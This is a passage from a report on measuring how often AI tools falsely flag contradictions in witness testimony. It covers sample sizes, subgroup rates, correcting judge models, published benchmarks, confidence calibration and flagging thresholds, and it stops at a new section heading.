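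A good tool can also fail a test of 1,000 items. A tool with a true false-flag rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of raising at least one false flag. With one false flag, the test needs about 1,600 items to keep the upper bound at 0.3%. Testers should choose the number of items in advance, because adding items until the result looks good makes the bound's stated confidence level invalid.

The items must also be independent, and details from the same file are not, because a tool that confuses two guards may repeat the mistake throughout the file. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of items per file and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same file. With 1,000 details from 20 files and a correlation of 0.1, the test is equivalent to one with about 170 independent items, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about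 1.8%.

Testing whole statements avoids the problem. If a tool raises no false flags in 59 consistent statements from different cases, the upper bound on the share of such statements it would falsely flag is 5%. The 59 statements would contain about 7,000 details if they were as long as the police students' statements.

Measuring recall requires its own sample of contradictions. If a test contains 34 contradictions and the tool finds 27, its measured recall is 79%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. This uncertainty is another reason to add contradictions to a test set, since 1,000 details from real statements may contain too few.

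### Separate rates for different witnesses

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some witnesses. Suppose 5% of the consistent items in a test come from interpreted testimony. If the tool wrongly flags 3% of the interpreted items and 0.16% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is about 0.3%. With the base rate and recall used above, about 95% of its flags would be correct for witnesses who testified without an interpreter, but only 48% for those who used one.

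At least three groups need separate rates:

- **Witnesses who use an interpreter.** The experts who label these items need the original recording and someone who understands the language, because a conflict in the English transcripts may come from the interpreters, as with the Spanish *tarde*.
- **Traumatised witnesses.** Their accounts may contain more apparent contradictions, especially after a long delay between interviews, as with the refugees whom Herlihy and colleagues interviewed.
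- **Non-native speakers.** Someone who says "I worked there until Friday" may mean "by Friday", and a tool that relies on the exact preposition would find a conflict that she never intended.

A tool can be unfair to one of these groups even if it treats every kind of difference the same way. For example, hard negatives might make up 10% of most witnesses' details but 30% of a traumatised witness's. The tool that flags 5% of hard negatives and 0.1% of ordinary items would then have a false-positive rate of 0.6% for most witnesses and 1.6% for the traumatised witness.

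Each group also needs a large enough sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups such as age groups as well as to whole trials. If a test of 1,000 items includes only 50 from interpreted testimony, finding no false contradictions in those 50 gives an upper bound of about 6% on the rate for that group. To bound the rate at 0.3% for each of the three groups, testers need about 1,000 consistent items per group. An asylum applicant may belong to all three groups, so testers should also include people who belong to all three.

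Testers could check whether interpretation causes false flags by having bilingual volunteers give the same consistent account twice, once in English and once through an interpreter. Any difference in the flag rate would then be unlikely to come from the story.

### Using another model as the judge

Thousands of expert labels are expensive, so developers may ask a second model to decide which flags are correct. The judge makes mistakes too, and they do not simply cancel out. If *P* is the tool's true precision, *a* is the share of correct flags that the judge accepts and *d* is the share of false flags that it rejects, then

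share accepted = *Pa* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct flags and rejects 70% of false ones. It would then accept 52% of the flags from the tool with a precision of 36%, making the tool look much better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a judge with the same error rates, whose raw score is too high if the true figure is below 75% and too low if it is above. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites research showing that judges remain inaccurate even after developers improve their prompts or train them to match human labels.

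If people label some of the same flags, testers can estimate *a* and *d* and correct the score:

*P* = (share accepted + *d* − 1) / (*a* + *d* − 1)

In the example this gives (0.52 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or about 36%. Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of human labels. If people label 100 correct and 100 false flags, the interval is about 10 percentage points either way, no matter how many more flags the judge reads. If people labelled a random 200 of the tool's flags without using the judge, it would be about 7 points either way. A judge this unreliable therefore gives a less precise estimate than human labels alone, though a more accurate one could save a lot of work.

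The correction fails if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the tool. Suppose both treat any use of the cleaner's badge as her own. The tool flags her denial that she went back in, the judge accepts the flag, and the test counts a false contradiction as a real one. Testers who estimate *d* from easier examples would not notice, because the judge may reject almost all false flags of other kinds. People should therefore label a random sample of the tool's own flags before seeing the judge's verdicts.

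## How often systems flag contradictions that are not there

The rate of false flags varies widely across published tests. In some, models flagged fewer than one in ten of the items that contained no contradiction, and in one they flagged more than nine in ten. Most of the models are now out of date, and only one test uses testimony.

### Witnesses to filmed crimes

Nair, Afroz and Akhtar (2025) built the MIND dataset for *Incongruence Identification in Eyewitness Testimony*. They showed people videos about 12 minutes long, most of them about crimes such as robbery and murder. An interrogator who did not know the details questioned each witness between 15 minutes and a few days later. Some witnesses had instructions to deceive the interrogator occasionally, at their own discretion.

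Nair and colleagues paired two witnesses' answers about the same part of a video. Four linguistics experts marked a pair as incongruent if the two answers were logically inconsistent. Of the 2,979 pairs, 1,850 (62%) are incongruent.

Nair and colleagues also developed a method called INTEND, in which an LLM compares two accounts on six points: who, what action, what object, when, where and why. For each point, the model labels one account as agreeing with the other, contradicting it, or leaving the point out. The third label is useful because it distinguishes leaving something out from denying it. They trained four small models this way.

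| Model with INTEND | Incongruent pairs flagged | Precision | Congruent pairs flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87% | 65% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 62% | 89% |
| Gemma 9B | 76% | 64% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 64% | 68% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the test pairs had the same mix of congruent and incongruent pairs as the whole dataset and that the published scores refer to the incongruent pairs. If both assumptions hold, Llama 3 flagged congruent pairs as often as incongruent ones, so its flags did not help tell the two apart.

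Nair and colleagues report that Mistral's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.71 to 0.75. But a program that flagged every pair would score 0.77, because so many of the pairs are incongruent.

In a smaller part of the study, 30 people rated the contradictions that Llama 3 reported in 15 examples. With a three-step version of INTEND, in 18% of ratings they judged that both statements could be true without any conflict, and in another 36% that some interpretation would make them not fully contradictory. By the strict definition needed for testimony, more than half of these ratings describe a false contradiction, compared with almost three quarters for a simpler prompt.

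The published errors illustrate several of the causes of false contradictions described earlier. With the simpler prompt, Llama 3 reported a conflict between one witness's answer and a blank, where the second witness had said nothing on the subject. In another case, it quoted a fatal beating that appears in neither witness's answer. INTEND avoided both errors, but in the second case only because it refused to discuss the material.

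People can make such mistakes too. In the paper's opening example, a woman kills two men. The first witness says she threw the second man off a roof, and the second witness says she used a knife. The printed explanation swaps the witnesses' accounts of both killings. The conflict is real, but a lawyer who relied on the explanation would question each witness about the other's story.

### Documents with planted conflicts

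Other researchers have tested models on whole documents. Li, Raheja and Kumar released ContraDoc in 2023, with 449 documents that each have one contradictory sentence and 442 consistent ones, averaging about 37 sentences per document. Tan and colleagues reused ContraDoc in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, asking GPT-4o whether each document contradicted itself.

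| How GPT-4o reached its answer | Consistent documents flagged | Inconsistent documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| It answered once | 40% | 76% |
| Majority of several answers, less random | 30% | 79% |
| Majority of several answers, more random | 28% | 77% |
| It answered once, then reviewed its answer | 14% | 67% |

Taking a majority vote over several answers (a method called self-consistency) removed about a quarter of the false flags without losing any real contradictions overall. Having the model review its answer removed almost two thirds of the false flags, but the model also missed more real contradictions. The same review made a weaker model, Llama 3.2 90B, much less useful. It wrongly flagged 12% of consistent documents, down from 25%, but found only 27% of inconsistent ones, down from 62%.

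A long list of quotations doesn't make a flag more trustworthy either. With majority voting at the less random setting, GPT-4o quoted an average of 3.6 sentences when it wrongly flagged a consistent document and 3.0 when it correctly flagged an inconsistent one. Tan and colleagues found the same general tendency across their methods.

*LegalWiz* uses pairs of sentences instead. Its 50 artificial documents belong to an invented aerospace company, and some of the planted conflicts are between two documents. The test consists of the pairs that at least one of three detectors flagged, plus any planted conflicts that all three missed. Human annotators decided which pairs were contradictions. The published scores imply that 38 of the 100 pairs within a document and 51 of the 306 pairs across documents were real contradictions.

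| Detector | Recall, same document | Precision, same document | Recall, two documents | Precision, two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 82% | 37% | 67% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 74% | 88% | 32% |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 89% | 89% | 76% | 66% |

Most work with testimony compares one account with another, so the columns for two documents are the closer match. In those columns, two in three of GPT-4o's flags were false, as were five in six of the NLI model's. Combining the two lowered the share of false flags, but only to a third. The test leaves out ordinary pairs that no detector flagged, so it cannot measure how often a detector would flag a pair chosen at random.

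In one case, the combined system wrongly flagged two sentences about legal summaries as contradictory. Under the first, staff would send the summaries to the other side automatically "upon submission". Under the second, two people had to approve them before submission. Both rules can hold because approval comes first. A system that compares testimony could make the same mistake with two events that happened one after the other.

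The highest rates of false flags come from CLAUSE, a collection of more than 7,500 contracts that a model had altered to introduce flaws. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, asked four models whether a document contained any discrepancies. For contracts with planted internal inconsistencies, about half of the test items were unaltered, and the published scores imply these rates:

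| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 95% |

Three of the four models flagged the untouched contracts more often than the altered ones, which suggests a problem with the test. The models received the original and altered versions together, so it may have been unclear which discrepancies to report. Roy Choudhury and colleagues also count ambiguity and missing terms as discrepancies, and real contracts contain plenty of both, so some of the "false" flags may be fair criticism of the original contract. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model invents contradictions, though it is a good reason not to ask one about "discrepancies" in testimony.

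### Real policies

Tests on unaltered documents avoid artificial conflicts, though nobody knows in advance how many contradictions the documents contain. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* used the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and ChatGPT. Two of the researchers checked every flag by hand and counted borderline cases as false.

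| Model | Prompt | Flags | Real contradictions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Simple | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | With a definition | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simple | 35 | 6 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | With a definition | 28 | 7 | 25% |

The policies total 52,601 words, or about 105 pages at 500 words a page. Even the most precise setting therefore produced about 13 false flags per hundred pages, and the least precise produced 38. Adding a worked example to GPT-5.2's longer prompt did not improve its precision, which was 23% with the example.

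Between 92% and 98% of the sentences the models quoted matched the policy, depending on the model and prompt. The models had shortened or merged the rest rather than inventing them, so their errors came mostly from misjudging real text.

The real contradictions found also differed between combinations of model and prompt. Of the 18 distinct ones, 15 turned up under only one combination. Each combination therefore missed most of the contradictions that the others found. The study gives no recall figure because the total number of real contradictions is unknown.

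*Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts between sections of a police department's rules, and tests it on 302 pairs of sections from one American department. Only 26 of the pairs (9%) conflict, a more realistic share than in most of these tests. When given the pairs, the system found 23 of the conflicts, and 40% of its conflict flags were correct. That implies it wrongly flagged 34 pairs, or about 12% of those without a conflict.

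Baker and colleagues chose to accept low precision, because a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false flag but never sees a conflict the system missed. This choice is sensible for a policy manual, but less so for testimony, where the reader may want to use the flag against the witness.

### Silence and longer passages

Some of the clearest evidence about what causes false flags comes from a November 2026 paper, though the model tested, GPT-4o mini, is much older. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) tested it on 1,050 claims, each paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The evidence contradicted the claim in 43% of the pairs. The model wrongly flagged 11% of the claims that the evidence supported, but 31% of those that the evidence did not settle. On a second set of sentence pairs, 19 of its 20 false flags were on neutral pairs.

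Added details, such as the cleaner's ladder, are neutral too. If these results carried over, the ladder would be almost three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a contradiction as a detail she had repeated.

Zahweh and colleagues also tested a stricter prompt, which counted two passages as contradictory only if they concerned the same thing, period and attribute and gave values that could not both be true. This is close to the definition a lawyer would want, but the model flagged 49% of the neutral pairs in the second set, so writing a strict rule into a prompt does not guarantee that the model will apply it.

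Longer passages produced more false flags. The researchers compared a Wikipedia passage with one, two, four and six consistent claims. False flags rose from 22 in 300 comparisons (7%) with one claim to 56 in 300 (19%) with six. The increase was smaller than it would have been if each claim had carried an independent 7% risk, in which case six claims would have produced a false flag 37% of the time. But the test did not go beyond six claims, and a witness's statement may contain a hundred details or more.

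### Comparing the results

The tests report different measures, but most give enough information to calculate both precision and the share of non-contradictory items that the system flagged.

| Test | What the system judged | Share of contradictions | System | Non-contradictory items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Two witnesses' answers | 62% | Mistral 7B with INTEND | 77% | 65% |
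| ContraDoc | A whole document | 50% | GPT-4o, majority vote | 28–30% | 72% |
| CLAUSE | A whole contract | About 50% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 48% |
| Zahweh and colleagues | A claim and its evidence | 43% | GPT-4o mini | 16% | 79% |
| *LegalWiz* | Sentences from two documents | 17% | NLI model and GPT-4o | 8% of pairs that some detector flagged | 66% |
| Policy Central | Two sections of police policy | 9% | Claude models | 12% | 40% |
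| Privacy policies | A whole policy | Unknown | GPT-5.2 with a definition | Unknown | 26% |

At the same base rate, Policy Central would be more precise than MIND's best system, Mistral with INTEND, even though its reported precision is much lower. If 3.4% of the items were contradictions, as in Krix and colleagues' experiment with police students, Policy Central's precision would be about 20%. The precision of Mistral with INTEND would be about 4%, hardly better than picking items at random.

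The rates for whole documents also differ from rates per detail. Each ContraDoc document has dozens of sentences that GPT-4o could flag, so a 30% rate per document could come from a low rate per sentence.

#### What the researchers counted as a contradiction

Several of the tests also use looser definitions than testimony requires. Their own examples include pairs that can both be true.

| Source | First statement | Second statement | How both can be true |
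|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Conner gave Shaun money and told him to hide | Conner put Shaun in touch with a man called Broadridge | Conner did both |
| ContraDoc | Someone slams a door | The door then opens | It bounces back |
| Privacy policies | TikTok does not share data for one kind of targeted advertising | It shares data with partners for purposes including advertising | The partners use it for other advertising |
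| Policy Central | Two hours of refresher training a year | Four hours of refresher training a year | The officer attends both courses |

INTEND reported no direct conflict between the two accounts of how Conner helped, and Nair and colleagues counted this as an error. Training a model on such labels would make it more likely to flag honest witnesses who had noticed different things. Under a strict definition of contradiction, some of the flags counted as correct in these tests would be false, and some of the misses would be correct decisions not to flag. Without relabelling the data, nobody can tell how much the rates would change.

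#### Planted and natural conflicts

Planted conflicts may also differ from natural ones. Zahweh and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini detected 79% of the conflicts they had created by swapping answers in documents, but only 67% of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages and 54% of those that required some reasoning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviews of scientific papers, includes an audit of 50 contradictions written by GPT-4.1 and warns that they may not resemble genuine errors.

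Using obvious planted conflicts mostly affects recall, but it can also lead to more false flags. A developer who sets a system's threshold using these conflicts may have to lower it to catch subtle real ones, and a lower threshold flags more innocent differences.

Test pairs that are easy to recognize as consistent can instead make a system look too accurate. In one of Zahweh and colleagues' tests, 95% of the flags were correct. But 333 of the 396 pairs without a conflict were near-copies of the same text, which two honest statements about the same evening rarely are. The model flagged only 5 of the near-copies, but it flagged 4 of the other 63 pairs, or about 6%.

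### Models released in 2026

There appears to be no published test of a 2026 model on witness testimony. MIND tested models of up to nine billion parameters, and tried GPT-4o mini only on the separate task of locating the conflicting words. Results on other material suggest that newer models are better but still flag false contradictions. In the PARCEL test of claims about court decisions, for instance, even the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, sometimes judged that a decision contradicted a claim when the decision did not address it.

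A newer model can also do worse in a system built around an older one. Baker and colleagues tried several replacements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the final step of Policy Central.

| Model in the final step | Conflicts found | Unrelated pairs correctly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 71% |

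A model that failed to dismiss an unrelated pair did not necessarily call it a conflict, since it could also label the sections similar or redundant. The comparison is also unfair to the newer models, because Baker and colleagues wrote the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and refined them on the same 302 pairs. Other AI models supplied most of the reference labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. Still, a company that switches to a newer model could see its error rates rise.

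### What carries over to witnesses

These results justify some caution about any contradiction a system flags in testimony. Several kinds of models quoted the text accurately but treated unsettled or merely different statements as contradictions. If a system has no published error rate, a lawyer has no good reason to assume that most of the contradictions it lists are real.

The tests do not measure the error rate of the products that lawyers and police now use. Those products may use better models, and their makers may have added checks that remove many false flags. The products may also do worse than the models did in the tests, because they have to find the related passages in a large file before they can compare them. MIND does not test that step, because people had already paired the answers to the same question.

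MIND also pairs only different witnesses, so it doesn't test how a system compares one person's earlier and later statements, or a statement with a door log. In many cases, those comparisons matter most. The witnesses in MIND had watched a film, and some had been told to lie, which probably raised the share of contradictions. None of the tests reports separate results for traumatised witnesses or for people who testified through an interpreter.

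Without collecting new testimony, researchers could relabel MIND's 1,129 congruent pairs under the strict definition, along with the incongruent pairs that two honest witnesses might have produced, and run current models on them with a neutral prompt. The pairs come from only 149 videos, and errors about the same video may be correlated. If a model raised no false flags, and each video counted as one independent item, the 95% upper bound on the share of videos with a false flag would be about 2%. The sample would still be far too small to establish the rate of 0.3% per detail that a checking tool needs, but the test would be the first direct measurement of a current model on what witnesses say.

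## Confidence and calibration when evidence is ambiguous

Since so many flags are false, readers need a way to tell which to trust. Some tools attach a confidence to each flag, such as 90%. This helps only if about 90% of the flags marked 90% are right. Readers also benefit from knowing why a flag's confidence is low, because the reason affects what they should do next.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

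A tool may be unsure because the evidence doesn't settle the matter (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has failed to understand evidence that does (epistemic uncertainty). *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but even a perfect one cannot resolve an ambiguous input.

The cleaner's case can produce both ambiguity in the testimony and uncertainty in the tool. She said she spoke to "nobody" and later that she spoke to the guard, and without the officer's question no reader can tell whether she contradicted herself. Her "about nine" does contradict the call note, which has her leaving at eight. But if the note reads "left prem 2000", the tool may not be sure that 2000 is a time. If it has to choose between "contradiction" and "no contradiction", it might give both pairs a 60%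 probability of contradiction.

| | "Nobody" and the guard | "About nine" and the call note |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of contradiction | 60% | 60% |
| Why the tool is unsure | The file lacks the officer's question | The tool can't read the shorthand |
| What would help | The interview recording | A person or a better model |

Adding "unsettled" as a possible output shows the difference. For "nobody", the tool might then assign 15% to contradiction, 10% to no contradiction and 75% to unsettled. For the call note, it might assign 57%, 38% and 5%, respectively.

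No formula can recover this difference from the single number. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a general version of this. They measure a model's epistemic uncertainty by how far its probabilities *p* are from the true ones, *p*\*:

KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) = Σ *p*\*(*k*) log [*p*\*(*k*) / *p*(*k*)], over every possible answer *k*

Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two answers. If both answers are equally likely, the distance is zero and the model has nothing left to learn. If one answer is certain, the distance is log 2, even though the model's output is the same.

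Tomov and colleagues also tested this on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. On trivia questions with one right answer, this method correctly identified which of two questions the model understood less well 73% to 91% of the time. On questions with several valid answers, it was right only 52% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Reading the model's internal state did little better, at 56% to 65%.

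Missing context can make a model look more certain. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes an experiment with 539 questions that were impossible to answer without clarification because the researchers had removed a key detail. The models rarely asked for it. They picked one reading and answered, and their measured uncertainty was lower than when they got a clear question wrong. All 16 methods of measuring uncertainty performed worse, on average, when the test included these questions, and a smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found a similar decline. A tool could therefore be very confident that the cleaner contradicted herself because it never considered a second meaning of "nobody".

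*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity from the possible readings of a question, before the model answers it. This suits testimony, where the test for a contradiction also starts by listing what each passage could mean. The method detected ambiguity better than methods based on the model's answers, but it scored only 63 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

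### Scoring a tool's confidence

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated tool gives pairs of statements an 80% probability of contradiction, about 80% of those pairs are contradictions.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a real contradiction and 0 otherwise:

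Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a tool that always states 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) instead sorts the flags into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |share right in group *m* − average confidence in group *m*|

The table works through ten invented flags.

| Flag | Confidence | Real contradiction? | Squared error |
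|---|---|---|---|
| "About nine"; the call note has eight | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| "Nine exactly"; the log has 21:14 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| "A knife and nothing else"; "a knife and a bag" | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| "Pants"; "jeans" | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| A van; later, a van with a ladder | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| "Its roof was bare"; "it had a ladder on the roof" | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| "The bar was shut"; a receipt shows it was open | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
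| "I never drive at night"; a ticket from 23:00 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| "About fifty people"; 47 names | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| Mr Khan in the shop; his father abroad | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

The squared errors add up to 2.85, so the Brier score is 0.285. The ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6|, or 0.15.

Three of the five flags in each group were right, so the tool's confidence doesn't help in choosing between flags. A tool that assigned 60% confidence to all ten would have a better Brier score (0.24) and an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be equally useless. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a tool's confidence distinguishes correct flags from incorrect ones.

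The Brier score has the advantage of rewarding honesty. If the true chance of a contradiction is *q*, the expected penalty for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. But ten flags are far too few for either score, because three right out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

### Good overall, bad on the flags

Most comparisons in a case file involve no contradiction, and a tool can be right about nearly all of those while being badly overconfident about its flags. In the earlier example, a tool checks 1,000 details, 34 of them contradictions, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose it is 90% confident in every flag and 99% confident whenever it finds no contradiction.

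| | Details | Confidence | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 90% | 36% | 54 points |
| Not flagged | 925 | 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) over all 1,000 details is about 0.04, which looks respectable. A seller could truthfully publish that figure even though the flags a witness would face are marked 90% confident and are wrong almost two thirds of the time. Testers should therefore measure calibration separately for the flags.

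A change in the base rate can cause the same problem. Suppose a tool is perfectly calibrated on a test in which half the pairs are contradictions. An output of 90% then corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a pair is a contradiction. In a file where only 3.4% of pairs are contradictions, the starting odds are 0.035 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 9 × 0.035, or 0.32 to 1, which is a probability of 24%. This correction assumes that contradictions in the file resemble those in the test, and that the same is true of the other pairs.

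### Scoring against divided experts

Expected calibration error (ECE) assumes that every item has one valid label, as *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) explains. This assumption fails for pairs of statements on which careful readers disagree. Using the majority label makes the problem worse because it rewards a tool for being certain when the experts were not.

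The alternative is to compare the tool's probabilities with the spread of expert opinion. If *h*ₖ is the share of experts who chose verdict *k*, then

score = Σ (*p*ₖ − *h*ₖ)², over the three verdicts

Suppose ten experts read the cleaner's statement "nobody" and her remark about the guard. Two say the statements contradict each other, one says they don't, and seven say there isn't enough evidence in the file to tell.

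| Tool's probabilities (contradiction, none, unsettled) | Score against the majority | Score against the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 1.52 | 0.74 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 15%, 10%, 75% | 0.095 | 0.005 |

A tool that is certain scores better against the majority label, while one that allows for the three dissenters scores better against the spread of labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on such spreads were also less confident about disputed items, averaging 61% compared with 73%.

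The spread of expert answers is also an imperfect guide to the truth. With only ten experts, the 70% figure for "unsettled" has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The experts may also all miss the same possibility, like the annotators who all overlooked that a man can have two phone numbers. A developer can't safely substitute a model's probabilities for the experts' opinions, because research cited in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the two match only partly.

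### How well current models' confidence tracks correctness

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested GPT-6 Sol, which writes text, and five decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. One of the five tasks was to find contradictions within a text, and some of the texts came from ContraDoc. GPT-6 Sol flagged 69% of the ContraDoc documents with a planted contradiction and 13% of the consistent ones. In the earlier test, GPT-4o flagged 76% and 40% respectively when it answered once, though the prompts differed.

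Across the five tasks, GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its decisions, including 69% of its mistakes. A lawyer who ignored every decision below 90% confidence would still see most of the errors. The decision models were usually less overconfident. On the contradiction task, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13 points on average, and a correct decision had higher confidence than a wrong one about 70% of the time. Their confidence scores are therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but not reliable enough to replace checking.

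#### Stated confidence

Older models were overconfident too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on a range of tasks. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and when spotting false answers, but underconfident on easier science and reading questions. If checking testimony follows this pattern, models will be most overconfident about the difficult pairs, where a reader most needs a warning.

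Accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models by Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the narrow task of guessing which answer a 17-year-old had written. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

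Chatbots can also be confidently wrong about legal questions. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three consumer chatbots on 60 Indian contract-law cases. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 19 cases, Perplexity in 9, and ChatGPT in 4. The prompt told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised its confidence.

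Models also seem to trust an answer more when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models sometimes gave up to 60% confidence to their own wrong answers but almost none to a user's wrong answers. A developer could present a flag to the model as someone else's claim and ask how likely it is to be right. But a model that tends to agree with users might accept the flag because it seems to come from one, so the developer would need to test the change.

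#### Repeated sampling and internal probabilities

Another way to estimate confidence is to run the comparison several times and count how often the model gives the same answer. This catches mistakes that the model makes in only some runs. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, objects that such methods measure whether a model is consistent rather than whether it is correct. If a model always treats the cleaner's badge as proof that she went back in, it will report the same false contradiction in every run. This may be why majority voting removed only about a quarter of GPT-4o's false flags on ContraDoc.

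A model's internal signals can be more informative about its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models tested had a well-calibrated internal signal of their own accuracy, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that the probabilities of a model's output words correlated strongly with accuracy, though some kinds of training weakened the link. Lawyers often can't see these probabilities in commercial products. Tomov and colleagues also found that internal signals did poorly on questions with several valid answers, so these signals may fail on pairs of statements where a witness's words have more than one meaning.

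### How sure a tool should be before it flags

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *C*(FP) be the cost of a false contradiction and *C*(FN) the cost of a missed one. If the probability of a contradiction is *p*, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(FP), and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(FN). Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *C*(FP) < *p* × *C*(FN)

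which rearranges to

*p* > *C*(FP) / (*C*(FP) + *C*(FN))

Only the ratio of the costs matters. The numbers below are invented, because there is no agreed price for either error.

| Use | Cost of a false contradiction | Cost of a missed one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence lawyer privately reviews a prosecution witness's statements | 3 | 57 | 5% |
| An asylum official relies on the flag in a decision | 19 | 1 | 95% |
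| The official must first ask the applicant to explain | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Checking a false flag takes the defence lawyer perhaps three minutes. A missed contradiction could lose her the case, but most would make no difference, so she might be willing to spend about an hour to find one. She should therefore see even unlikely contradictions. In the asylum case, a false contradiction could help send a refugee back to persecution, while an official who misses a real one still has the rest of the evidence. A false flag does less harm if the official has to ask the applicant about the conflict before relying on it and the applicant gets a fair chance to answer.

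The formula works only if the probability is calibrated. If a tool gives a probability of 95% but is right only 60% of the time, an official who applies the 95% threshold will accept far more false contradictions than the threshold is meant to allow.

The choice of model also depends on how harmful a missed contradiction is compared with a false flag. On Liu and colleagues' test of whether a text was faithful to its source, GPT-6 Sol and a decision model from Perplexity had the same balanced accuracy, 83%. But GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged 29% of the faithful texts and missed 6% of the unfaithful ones, while Perplexity's model wrongly flagged 3% and missed 32%. If those rates applied to 1,000 details with 34 contradictions, GPT-6 Sol would find about nine more contradictions and raise about 247 more false flags. It would be the better choice only if a missed contradiction were at least 28 times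 as harmful as a false flag.

#### Who should set the costs

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) argues that the lawyer or firm using a legal research tool should choose how much risk to accept, because the stakes vary from case to case and the vendor doesn't know them. Demir knows of no study that has compared the harm of a wrong citation with the burden of a needless check.

This is reasonable for the defence lawyer, who acts for a client and spends her own time on the false flags. It is much less reasonable when someone else suffers from the error. An asylum official who wants to clear a backlog may undervalue the harm to a refugee, and a cross-examiner has little reason to care about an honest witness. For decisions by public authorities, the government should set the relative weight of false flags and missed contradictions after hearing from people who represent applicants and witnesses.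 It should publish that weighting so that courts and the public can challenge it, and officials should not be able to change it from case to case.

### Letting the tool decline to answer

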